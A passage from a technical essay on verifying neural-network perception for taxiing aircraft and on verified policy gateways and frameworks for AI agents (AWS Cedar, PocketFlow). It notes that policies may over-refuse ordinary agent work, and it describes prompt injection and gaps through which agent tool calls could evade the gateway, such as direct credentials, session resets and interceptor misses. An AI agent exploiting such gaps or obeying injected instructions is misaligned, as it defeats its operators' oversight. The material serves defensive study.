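Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a random draw from these measured rates and combined it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. They then used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to find the chance of breaking either limit within a given number of steps. The model's size depends on how many answers the network can give, not on how many parameters the network has, so the method also suits much larger networks. One calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

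The published rates imply that, in this model, an aircraft pointing straight along the centreline turns unnecessarily 39% of the time. From that state, it exceeds the heading limit within two decisions about 1% of the time. These figures are not forecasts for a real aircraft, because each turn in the model moves the aircraft a whole strip sideways.

### Three strips and a gust of wind

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives TaxiNet's rates for a taxiway divided into only three strips, a smaller example that can be worked by hand.

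| True strip | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.319 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.002 | 0.962 | 0.036 |
| Right | 0 | 0.398 | 0.602 |

Suppose that the controller moves the aircraft one strip to the right when the estimate is "left", one strip to the left when it is "right", and straight ahead when it is "centre". After each move there is a 10% chance that a gust pushes the aircraft one strip to the right. (The controller and the gust are invented for this example, and it ignores heading.)

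With a perfect network, the aircraft would never leave the taxiway. A gust could push it into the right strip, but the controller would bring it back to the centre before the next gust. With TaxiNet's rates, an aircraft in the right strip gets the estimate "centre" with probability 0.398 and goes straight. A gust then pushes it off the taxiway with probability 0.1, so the chance of leaving from the right strip is 0.398 × 0.1 = 0.0398 per step. From the centre strip, the chance is 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

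An aircraft that starts in the centre has probability 0.962 × 0.1 + 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0980 of being in the right strip after one step. The same kind of sum gives the other entries in the table.

| Steps | Left | Centre | Right | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0324 | 0.8694 | 0.0980 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0480 | 0.8205 | 0.1272 | 0.0043 |
| 3 | 0.0560 | 0.7993 | 0.1352 | 0.0095 |

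After three steps the aircraft has left the taxiway with a probability of almost 1%, although the controller has no faults.

### When the measured rates stop applying

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their result assumes the test pictures are independent samples from the same distribution as the pictures the aircraft encounters in use.

Even if both assumptions hold, the measured rates are only estimates. TaxiNet never reported "heading right" in 2,101 pictures of an aircraft heading left, but with 95% confidence the true rate of that error could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of breaking a limit. FACT was much slower than PRISM and could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Even to get that far, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, though this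 made very little difference in the one case they compared. The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of pictures but not for differences between the conditions in the pictures and those in use, so a million pictures taken at noon would give a narrow interval that might be badly wrong at dusk.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones and found that the network gave the correct heading for 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. They also calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. The figures below are the worst case for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

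| Light during the two stretches | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all pictures | 0.307 |

A single matrix for all pictures gives a probability ten times too high in good light and little more than half the correct figure in the dark. It also treats the light as changing at random from one picture to the next, whereas real darkness continues across consecutive pictures.

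Errors that persist are more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose the aircraft in the three-strip example starts in the right strip. If errors are independent, the network reports "centre" three times in a row with probability 0.398³, or about 6%. If the error comes from glare on the camera that doesn't clear, the probability could be as high as 40%. The chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps rises from 6.6% to about 11%, although the error rate for any single picture is the same. Separate matrices for bright and dark conditions account for errors that persist because of the light, but not for a skid mark that causes errors in ten successive pictures on a bright day.

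Another response is to detect pictures that the network is likely to get wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside TaxiNet that accompanied errors on 5,554 test pictures, and used them as a run-time guard. If a picture triggers the guard, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it gives up or enters a safe state. About 82% of the pictures passed. Among those, TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading, so most of its errors got past the guard. Their model of the system also assumes that the aircraft stays still during retakes and that each new picture has an independent chance of passing. On a real taxiway, the aircraft would keep rolling, and the same patch of glare could make successive pictures fail.

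Other detectors flag pictures unlike those in the training data. They miss any picture that misleads the network but is close to the training data by the detector's measure, and an attacker can try to find one.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, test for a change of conditions before anyone relies on the system in a new place. They replace each error rate with an interval and calculate the lowest probability of success for any rates within those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its true error rates lie within the intervals. The result is a statement such as "with 70% confidence, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time."

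In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. Four data sets from the original conditions received confidence scores between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten with a large added bias all scored zero. The scores separated the two groups clearly, but Peper and colleagues excluded smaller biases, where a test would be most useful, because they could not establish whether these lay inside or outside the original model. The score is a median over the vehicle's possible positions, so the rates could be wrong in almost half of them without lowering it much. The proof was also cautious, guaranteeing a success rate of only 58% in conditions where every simulated run succeeded.

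An adversary can choose when the light changes or paint a false centreline. Watson and colleagues partly address this with a rule that bounds the risk for any sequence of conditions from a fixed list. If no condition on the list produces an error with probability above *ε* in one stretch, then the probability of an error in *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*, whatever order the conditions come in. With *ε* = 1% and ten stretches, the bound is 9.6%. The rule requires the aircraft to finish each stretch in a good enough position to start the next, and it doesn't cover conditions that aren't on the list, such as a painted line.

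Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, model how geometric changes alter the image and calculate an outer limit on where the system could go, without using measured error rates. The limit covers the worst case as well as the average one, but only for the kinds of change they model.

### Assuming nothing about the network

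In the other 2023 study, Păsăreanu and colleagues went further and allowed TaxiNet's estimates to be wrong in any way. They calculated the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the aircraft safe, meaning that any other assumption that guarantees safety is at least as strict.

To find the assumption, they modelled the controller and aircraft so that any estimate could arrive at any step. They marked the states that broke a limit, then worked backwards to mark every state from which no choice of estimates could prevent a violation. The assumption forbids any estimate that would lead to a marked state.

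One version of the assumption refers to the aircraft's true position and is used mainly to write requirements for the network. For example, an aircraft in the right strip and heading right has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn, so the network may give any of those three, even though two of them are false. This requirement is easier to meet than perfect accuracy, and the researchers' industry partner has used such rules to help define what the network must do.

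A run-time monitor can't use that version, because the aircraft doesn't know its true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated a second version that refers only to the estimates. For three strips it has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. For 101 strips it has 301, compared with 92,709, and took 82 seconds to generate.

The monitor can catch false estimates using only the estimates themselves because it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. It starts from a known position. Each estimate determines the controller's command, and in the model each command determines where the aircraft goes next. For *n* strips the monitor has 3*n* − 2 states, one for each combination of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach without breaking a limit. It blocks any estimate whose command would take the aircraft over the edge.

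The guarantee holds for every network, in any light and against any attacker who controls only the pictures. But it requires the aircraft to start exactly at the monitor's assumed position and respond exactly as the model predicts. The gust in the three-strip example would violate this requirement. The aircraft would be in the right strip while the monitor still placed it in the centre, so the monitor would permit a right turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

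The monitor also interrupts the aircraft often, and the system aborts whenever the monitor is triggered. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of triggering it approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually brake to a halt, so aborting is tolerable if it doesn't happen on every journey.

### Perception contracts

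Most engineers want something between trusting measured averages and trusting nothing. A perception contract gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of outputs that the network may produce. For TaxiNet, it might allow an error of 2 metres near the centreline but only half a metre near the edge. The contract has to meet two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call conformance and correctness:

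- Conformance: in every state *x* and every environment the contract covers, the network's output belongs to *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in *M*(*x*), the system stays within a chosen set of safe states.

Engineers can prove correctness, which concerns only the controller and the physics, but they can only test conformance on data, because it concerns the camera, the network and the weather. A perception contract thus puts the unproved part of the argument into one clear condition.

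Miao and colleagues also use these contracts while the system runs. The true state is unknown at that point, so they use the contract in reverse to find which states could have produced the output just received. The controller then acts on the riskiest of them. If a car's camera network reports 30 metres to the vehicle ahead, but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the car brakes as if it were 22. Different situations can give the same input, so the method looks for an action that is safe in all of them.

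Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cars that used cameras to follow a lane and keep their distance in varied weather. The original system violated a safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction preserved safety in 33 of these (73%) and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the set of possible states did not always include the true one. A second trained neural network supplies that set, so the correction can fail in unfamiliar conditions for much the same reason as the network it corrects.

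### Giving the monitor its own inputs

Aviation engineers have long had another way to use a component they can't certify, which they call run-time assurance. The component controls the aircraft, and a simpler, trusted monitor switches control to a trusted fallback if the aircraft approaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) opens with a student pilot whose aircraft was falling through 9,000 feet and who did not respond when an instructor shouted over the radio to recover. A run-time assurance system recovered the aircraft automatically. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer technique, control barrier functions, on the VISTA, a research F-16. These functions limit commands so that the aircraft stays within a set of safe states.

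The main standard for unmanned aircraft is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). It allows an aircraft to use a "complex function", such as a neural network, that has not gone through the usual certification. Four trusted components surround this function. An input manager prepares the data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides the fallback, and a switch selects which function is in control.

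F3269 classifies all data as assured or unassured, and trusted components may use unassured data only after the input manager has checked it. One check, called dynamic consistency, compares independently measured quantities using a known model of how they should behave together. For example, the warehouse robot could compare its distance readings with the rotation of its wheels.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the standard in which the complex function's output went straight to the monitor and the switch. The working group was still debating whether one or both of these signals should pass through the input manager. The route matters because malformed output from an untrusted network could corrupt the monitor that is meant to catch the network's mistakes. Nagarajan and colleagues want the designer to protect the monitor from unassured data whichever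 route is used. The trusted components must also meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that software which processes data before it reaches the monitor may need the same level as the monitor.

TaxiNet's estimates are unassured. If the monitor also relied on them for the aircraft's position, one false estimate could cause errors in both the controller and the monitor. Checking an estimate for conflicts requires other evidence to compare it with, so the monitor needs a separate source of position data.

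That source can be much less accurate than the camera. Suppose a satellite receiver gives the aircraft's distance from the centreline to within 2 metres, and the aircraft may drift another metre sideways while it brakes. The limit is 8 metres, so the monitor should stop the aircraft when the receiver shows 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 metres. The aircraft would steer badly using a receiver with that much error, so it still needs the camera. But if TaxiNet steers it too far from the centreline, the monitor stops it before it leaves the taxiway. The safety argument now depends on the 2-metre bound, which might fail near a large building that reflects satellite signals.

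Several sensors are better than one if they fail for different reasons. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical equipment and use voting to identify a faulty one. Voting gives little protection against failures with a shared cause, such as the loss of the common power supply mentioned earlier. Three copies of TaxiNet using the same camera would add no protection, because they would all give the same wrong answer.

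Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends using formal methods to verify that the arrangement as a whole limits the aircraft to safe behaviour. Such a proof assumes that the monitor acts early enough and that the fallback can handle the situation when it takes over. Under the approach Nagarajan and colleagues describe, designers have to check both assumptions for every condition in which the complex function will operate. The aircraft must not use the function in any condition where no monitor can detect a problem or no fallback can deal with it.

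Taxiing is an easy case because the fallback can brake, and braking doesn't require the aircraft's position. In the air, a fallback usually needs reliable inputs of its own, such as altitude and speed. One of the standard's worked examples, a German cargo drone, avoids some of this difficulty by flying only over unpopulated land. If the drone crosses its permitted boundary, the trusted components end the flight before it can reach people on the ground. Those components still need the locations of the boundary and the drone.

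## A verified policy language behind Amazon's gateway for AI agents

A monitor on an aircraft can limit what a neural network does even if no one has verified the network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, applies the same idea to AI agents. In these programs, a language model decides which software tools to call and with what arguments. A customer-service agent, for example, might look up an order and then call a tool that pays a refund.

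AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. The model can make mistakes, and an attacker can hide instructions in text it reads (prompt injection). To take any action, such as paying a refund, the model must request a tool call, which other software then makes.

AWS checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway, which passes each call to a policy engine and forwards only those the engine allows. Administrators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. The service became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Cedar's decision procedure is the verified core, and several adapters prepare the requests it evaluates.

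### How Cedar decides

A Cedar request identifies who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and what they want to act on (the resource). It also includes a context, which here contains the tool's arguments. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that match it. A sample policy in AWS's *Policy Overview* permits a user called "refund-agent" to call the refund tool if the amount is below 500.

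Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. If no policy matches, Cedar denies the request, so agents can't use a new tool until a permit policy covers it. A matching forbid policy overrides any number of permits, so adding a permit can't accidentally lift a prohibition.

Errors are an exception to this caution. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). Ignoring a forbid policy can allow a request that the policy was meant to block, whereas ignoring a permit policy can only remove a permission. Suppose a policy forbids refunds when an argument called `riskScore` is above 80. If a request arrives without that argument, the policy causes an error, and a permit policy may then let the refund through. Cedar's validator prevents this by checking policies in advance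 against a schema, which lists the tools, arguments and types that a request may contain. The validator's guarantee assumes well-formed input, meaning that real requests match the schema.

### A proved model and a tested program

Cedar's developers wrote its central parts twice, once as a 1,673-line model in Lean. They proved seven properties of that model. Four confirm the rules for combining policies, including that the order of the policies makes no difference. The other three are that Cedar can safely skip policies irrelevant to a request, that validated policies never cause type errors, and that every function finishes.

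The seven theorems don't cover the Rust version, which decides real requests. To check that it behaves like the verified version, the developers run both on millions of randomly generated policies and requests and investigate every difference. They do this daily, with six hours for each kind of test. By 2024 the developers had found 21 bugs through these comparisons and related tests, and four more while working on the proofs.

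The tests also missed some bugs. One was in the Rust program's implementation of Cedar's `in` operator, which policies use to check, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The random tests never produced an input that exposed the error. The policy parser had no Lean model, and the tests missed a crash on malformed policies because the generators produced only correctly written ones. The developers have fixed all of these bugs.

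Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean version in production, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many libraries. They also judged that tools for proving Rust code correct, including Aeneas, weren't ready. Microsoft has since used Aeneas on SymCrypt, so that judgement may soon be out of date. For now, the evidence is strongest for the rules that combine policies, which take only a few lines of code, and weaker for unusual values inside a policy's conditions.

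### Policies that allow nothing or everything

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a program can translate a policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver then searches for a request that makes the formula true. If none exists, the policy allows no requests.

AWS gives the example of a refund policy that requires a customer's tier to be "Gold" *and* "Platinum", where the author meant "or". Another policy allows a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which is always true. The analysis can also find conflicts between policies. If one policy permits gold customers' refunds under $100 and another forbids gold customers' refunds under $500, the permit has no effect.

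It can also compare an old policy with a new one. In another AWS example, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200. This narrows the exclusion, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five analyses of this kind are sound and complete, meaning that they miss no violations and report only real ones. The proofs assume a correct solver and well-formed inputs. As with Cedar itself, the production service is a Rust program that AWS tests daily against the Lean version. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers.

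None of these analyses would detect that someone typed 5,000 instead of 500, because the policy is consistent with either limit and only the company knows which one it wants.

### One refund request and its adapters

AWS's overview uses a refund request as an example. A user logs in and receives a token, a signed record with the user identifier "user-123" and the username "refund-agent". The model then asks to call the refund tool for order 12345 with an amount of 450. The gateway combines the token with the tool call. The identifier becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, and the gateway itself is the resource. The arguments go into the context, and the username and other details from the token become "tags" on the principal. The sample policy matches because 450 is below 500, so Cedar allows the call.

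Three adapters contribute to such a request, and AWS's customers can add a fourth, called an interceptor.

| Adapter | What it supplies | What Cedar's decision assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Login token to user attributes | The principal and its tags | The attributes are correct and still current |
| Model output to tool arguments | The context | The arguments have the right types, and any that state facts are true |
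| Tool description to schema | The permitted names and types | The description matches what the tool does |
| Interceptor | Added or rewritten arguments | The code ran, and what it looked up was correct |

The token is better protected than the arguments, because the model can't change a signed attribute without invalidating the signature. But a signature shows only who issued the attribute. In a chat application that AWS describes, custom code adds the employee's department to the token at login. If that code looks up the wrong department, the token contains the wrong department with a valid signature. If the employee changes department after logging in, the token is out of date.

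The model chooses the arguments, so a policy that relies on a fact in one of them can fail if the model gets that fact wrong. A limit on the amount still works, however the model arrived at the number, because the tool pays the number it receives. But another of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds when the argument `orderDate` is more than 90 days in the past. If the model enters last week's date for a year-old order, the policy doesn't match and a permit can let the refund through, although AWS concludes that late refunds "will also be denied". The rule works only if the refund tool checks the date against its own records or an interceptor fills it in.

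The gateway generates the schema from the tools' descriptions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an "integer" in a description becomes a whole number in Cedar, and a "number" becomes a decimal. The type doesn't include units, so validation doesn't catch a change of units like the one that crashed the warehouse robot. Suppose a refund tool counts in cents, and the policy for a $500 limit permits amounts below 50,000. If a developer later changes the tool to count in dollars, the amount is still a whole number, so the policy still passes validation, but it now permits refunds of up to $49,999.

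### A user from nowhere

An interceptor is custom code that can rewrite a request before Cedar evaluates it. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses one for an insurance company that wants to stop users in the EU from reading individual claims. Cedar can't query a database, so the interceptor looks up the user's region and adds it to the tool's arguments as `geography`. If the value is "EU", a Cedar policy forbids the tools that return individual claims.

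The sample code labels a user "UNKNOWN" if it can't find the user's region. No forbid policy mentions that label, and a broad permit policy allows every logged-in user to use every tool. As a result, one of AWS's own test cases would fail. In the table of expected results, a user called adjuster002 is in the EU and should not be able to read a claim's details. But the printed list of regions has no entry for adjuster002, so the interceptor would supply "UNKNOWN" and Cedar would allow the request.

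AWS notes that the list is for demonstration and that a real system would use a database, but a database can also have missing entries. A safer policy would permit access to individual claims only for regions on an approved list. Default deny would then block anyone whose region is missing or misspelled.

The value that the interceptor adds also sits among the arguments that the model chose, because a Cedar policy for the gateway can read tool inputs only from there. If someone switches the interceptor off, any `geography` value in a request comes from the model, and Cedar can't distinguish it from one that the interceptor set. Whoever maintains the gateway has to ensure that the interceptor always runs and overwrites that field.

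### Three refunds of 400

Suppose the model sends three refund requests of 400 each for the same customer. Each is below 500, so Cedar allows all three and the customer receives 1,200. Cedar has applied the policy correctly, because the policy limits individual refunds, not their total. Plain Cedar also couldn't enforce a limit of, say, 1,000 a day from these requests alone, because it evaluates each one without any record of the others.

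Something else has to keep the running total. An interceptor could read the total from a database and attach it to each request, and a policy could then check that the total plus the new amount is at most 1,000. If three calls for refunds of 400 arrive one after another, the sums are 400, 800 and 1,200, and Cedar denies the third call. But agents can make several calls at once. If the interceptor handles all three calls before the database records any refund, it supplies a total of 0 each time, so every sum is 400 and Cedar allows all three.

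Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization. The decision was right for the total that the policy engine received, but the total changed before the payment went out. Waiting for human approval makes this more likely, because other payments may use up the budget while the manager is deciding. To prevent it, Peng and Wu require the whole system to produce a result that could have occurred if the requests had run one at a time, each checked against the total immediately before its own payment.

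The refund service's own database can meet this requirement by checking the total and recording the refund in a single transaction. But Peng and Wu point out that this puts the rule in the service's code, where the people responsible for policy can't easily read or change it. Their prototype, MasuGate, keeps the rule in a separate policy and makes the service protect the total from the decision until the payment.

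In August 2026, AWS introduced its own answer, Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Whoever writes a Dogwood policy has to choose carefully what to add up. In AWS's example, three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each one arrives, while a policy that adds up requests denies the third. For the refunds, a policy that adds up requests would reach 1,200 on the third call and deny it. However, a refund that was requested but later failed would still count towards the limit.

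AWS's *Temporal policies*, the manual for this feature, also warns that the gateway keeps a separate history for each session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. If an agent's software starts a new session for every refund, the total resets to zero each time, and the three refunds of 400 all pass. The history also covers at most 24 hours. A limit on what one customer can receive across all sessions therefore still belongs in the refund service.

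InfoQ reports that policies with conditions that rely on memory lose the automated analysis available for Cedar. An administrator therefore can't run the automated check for contradictions on a policy that keeps a running total.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS states that enforcement "applies to all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". Whether all of an agent's traffic goes through the Gateway depends on the customer's setup. If the agent can also run code on a computer that stores a password for the refund service, it could call the service directly, without Cedar checking the request.

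The gateway leaves any tool that the policies would always deny off the list it shows the model. AWS argues that the model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. Hiding the tool makes accidental calls less likely, but a model could still learn its name or address from a document or from training data. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a hidden tool still needs a check if an agent can call it. AWS's gateway checks the calls that pass through it, so the remaining risk is that an agent reaches the tool without going through the gateway. The surest remedy is to give the refund service's credentials only to the gateway and make the service reject all other callers.

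The gateway also has a "log only" mode, in which the policy engine records whether it would allow or deny each call but blocks nothing. AWS recommends starting in this mode to test new policies. If nobody switches to enforcement afterwards, calls that the engine correctly marks as denied will still go through.

### Rules that start out in English

Administrators can also describe their rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. AWS checks the translation against the schema and then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks catch many mistakes, but they can't establish that the policy matches what the administrator meant, because the English description has no formal meaning to compare it with.

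Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, measured how often such translations go wrong. They had a model write policies for 200 cases and compared each one with a reference policy. When the model wrote the policies directly, 132 of the 200 allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. Their system raised this to 178. It breaks the rules into small statements, has a person or another model approve each one, and calculates from them which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A verifier then returns any counterexample to the model so it can repair the policy.

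They illustrate the remaining difficulty with a musician who shares an album online. One rule is that band members may download any track. A model could give each user a role and allow downloads by anyone whose role is "band member", including members of every other band on the site. This policy is consistent and passes every later check, so a reviewer has to catch the error when approving the schema.

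A policy can also err by refusing too much. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used models to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. They replayed recorded runs of agents on ordinary benchmark tasks. In one group of 300 runs, 89 included an attempt to change a record, and Cedar blocked them all. They treat this as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy than earlier handwritten rules did. Some refusals were probably correct, since the policy requires confirmation before a change. But a policy that refused every change would have had the same score, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether agents could still do their work. They acknowledge that developers tend to switch off protection that gets in the way.

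### The case for the gateway, and outside assessments

AWS argues for a single gateway outside the model by comparing it with the alternatives. A fixed sequence of steps is easier to control but loses the flexibility that people use agents for. People asked to approve every action get tired and begin approving without much scrutiny. Checks inside each tool are harder to bypass than instructions to the model, but they are scattered across many programs. The gateway gives auditors one set of readable rules, and an attacker who manipulates the model can change its requests but not the rules that Cedar applies.

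The company's representatives go somewhat further in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, saying that Lean proves the policy language correct and that they know of no competitor with this type of guarantee. Their claim fairly describes the Lean model, but it doesn't mean that the company wanted to pay every refund that passes the gateway.

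*Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (Conijn, 2026), written for the consultancy Xebia, supports the design. In Conijn's example, a prompt injection causes an agent to try to approve a $2,000 expense with a tool meant for amounts up to $50, and Cedar denies the call before the tool runs. Conijn still advises developers to keep the same check inside the tool. That check would also apply to a call that bypassed the gateway.

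Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested a similar gateway of their own, which uses Cedar and also removes protected data from the tools' replies. They ran 3,621 trials, some of them under attack, with simulated versions of two business applications. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the gateway cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%, although the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

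The results are good evidence for this type of gateway, but they come from a company that uses one in its own product, and they don't measure AWS's service. Millstone and colleagues' guarantees apply only if every relevant call passes through the gateway and is translated faithfully into the terms the policies use. They also found a failure that no check on tool calls would prevent. In four trials, the gateway kept a protected value from reaching the agent, but the agent worked it out from other information and included it in its answer.

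## An agent framework proved safe for any action the model chooses

Cedar's rules for combining policies have a machine-checked proof, but the software that runs the agent does not. This software, called an agent framework, repeatedly prompts the language model for the next action and carries it out. In *Containment Verification* (2026), Moon and Varshney prove that a small framework called PocketFlow keeps to three rules whatever action the model chooses. They know of no earlier proof of this kind for an agent framework.

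They chose PocketFlow because it is minimal. According to its README, the framework has 100 lines of code, compared with 405,000 for LangChain, a popular alternative. An application is a graph of nodes, each of which does one job and then returns a text label that selects the next node. In *Chapter 3*, a tutorial from The Pocket, the model decides whether to look something up or reply, and the node returns "search" or "answer". The framework has no built-in tools, so an agent's developer also writes the code that searches the web or opens a file.

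### Letting the model ask for anything

A label such as "search" reveals little about what the agent is about to do to the outside world. Moon and Varshney's version of the framework therefore accepts only typed actions. An action belongs to one of four kinds and carries its details with it, such as the path of a file to read. A dispatch loop receives each action and checks it against a policy with three rules:

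- The agent may read a file only if its path lies in a chosen folder, the workspace.
- The agent may call a tool only if the tool is on an approved list.
- The agent may take another step only while it is within a fixed limit.

If the action complies, the loop emits an event that represents the effect. Otherwise it rejects the action.

Moon and Varshney's proof allows any value of the action type wherever the framework would request an action from the language model, so it contains no description of the model itself. Verification researchers call this technique "havoc". Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, must then prove that the rules hold for every such value. Other tools treat unknown code the same way. Certora's *The Methods Block*, part of the manual for a verifier of blockchain programs, describes its broadest havoc setting as "always sound", meaning that it never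 leads the verifier to accept a false conclusion.

The proof covers every possible file path with only two cases, whereas testing could never try them all. If the path passes the check, the read event complies with the policy, and if it fails, the loop emits no read event. Most of the work in the proof is showing that the loop runs the check on every route through the program.

The core therefore assumes almost nothing about the model's choices and doesn't need faithful input. Unlike the `orderDate` in a refund request, a request to read a file makes no claim about the world that could be false, so the loop can check it using only the path.

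### Two state machines and a theorem

Moon and Varshney model the framework as two state machines. The abstract machine records the files read, the tools called and the number of steps taken, which is little more than the rules mention. The concrete machine models the dispatch loop in more detail and keeps a history of the run. Both have a next step for every possible action, because a rejected action also counts as a step.

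The concrete machine *refines* the abstract one if someone can define which of their states and events correspond, such that:

1. The two machines start in corresponding states.
2. Whenever the machines are in corresponding states and the concrete machine takes a step on some action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, and their new states correspond too.
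3. If the abstract machine's step obeys the abstract policy, the concrete machine's step obeys the concrete policy.

Suppose the workspace is `/work/agent` and the model outputs a request to read `/work/agent/notes.txt`. The concrete machine checks the path, adds it to the list of files read and updates its history. The abstract machine takes the same action and adds the path to its own list. If the request is for `/etc/passwd`, both machines reject it and neither list changes.

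By the soundness theorem, if the abstract machine obeys its policy on every sequence of actions and the concrete machine refines the abstract machine, then every step of the concrete machine obeys the concrete policy, whatever the model chooses.

For any run of the concrete machine, the proof uses the same actions to build a matching run of the abstract machine, one step at a time. The first premise covers all sequences, so the abstract run obeys the policy. Condition 3 then implies that the concrete run obeys it too. The argument doesn't depend on how the model picked the actions.

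To establish the second premise, the verifier also needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the limit is ten steps, for example, the invariant includes the condition that the counter never exceeds ten. A step taken at nine raises the counter to ten, and the loop then stops.

### From the machine to the running program

The theorem is about a mathematical machine, and a separate corollary extends it to the deployed system. Under the corollary, every external effect of the running software obeys the policy if each effect corresponds to an event in the concrete machine. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It combines complete mediation with the requirement that each event correctly represents what the software does.

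Dafny compiles the verified loop into Python. Where the proof used havoc, the Python program calls a shim that gets an action from the real model. Several parts of the result remain in the trusted base.

| Trusted part | What it must do | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parser of the model's output, and the shim | Supply typed actions and cause no other effects | The parser runs the model's text as Python code |
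| Policy | Express what the owner wants | The approved list includes a tool that can email files to anyone |
| Match between events and effects | Represent every effect by the right event | A node opens a file without going through the loop |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | Check the proof and translate the program correctly | The compiled program omits a check |
| Python runtime, operating system and hardware | Run the program as written | A bug lets one part of the program overwrite another |

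The parser is less of a risk here than in most of the earlier cases. If it turns a request for one file into a request for another, the agent may do its job badly, but the loop still checks the path it will use. The claim of safety for "every possible AI output" in one version of the paper's abstract is slightly too strong. The theorem covers every typed action, and the model's raw text becomes a typed action only after parsing.

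Effect exclusivity is harder to secure. PocketFlow's nodes are ordinary Python functions, which can normally open files and network connections. If a developer adds a node that does so directly, the loop never receives an action to check. Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. But a direct call from a node creates no event, so checking the record would not reveal it. They recommend adding a sandbox and isolating the program's privileges. A verified kernel like the one on the helicopter could provide part of that protection.

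*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that an agent's environment stays within its security rules even if the model is hostile. The proof depends on a similar condition, that a monitor mediates every action.

### What counts as inside the workspace

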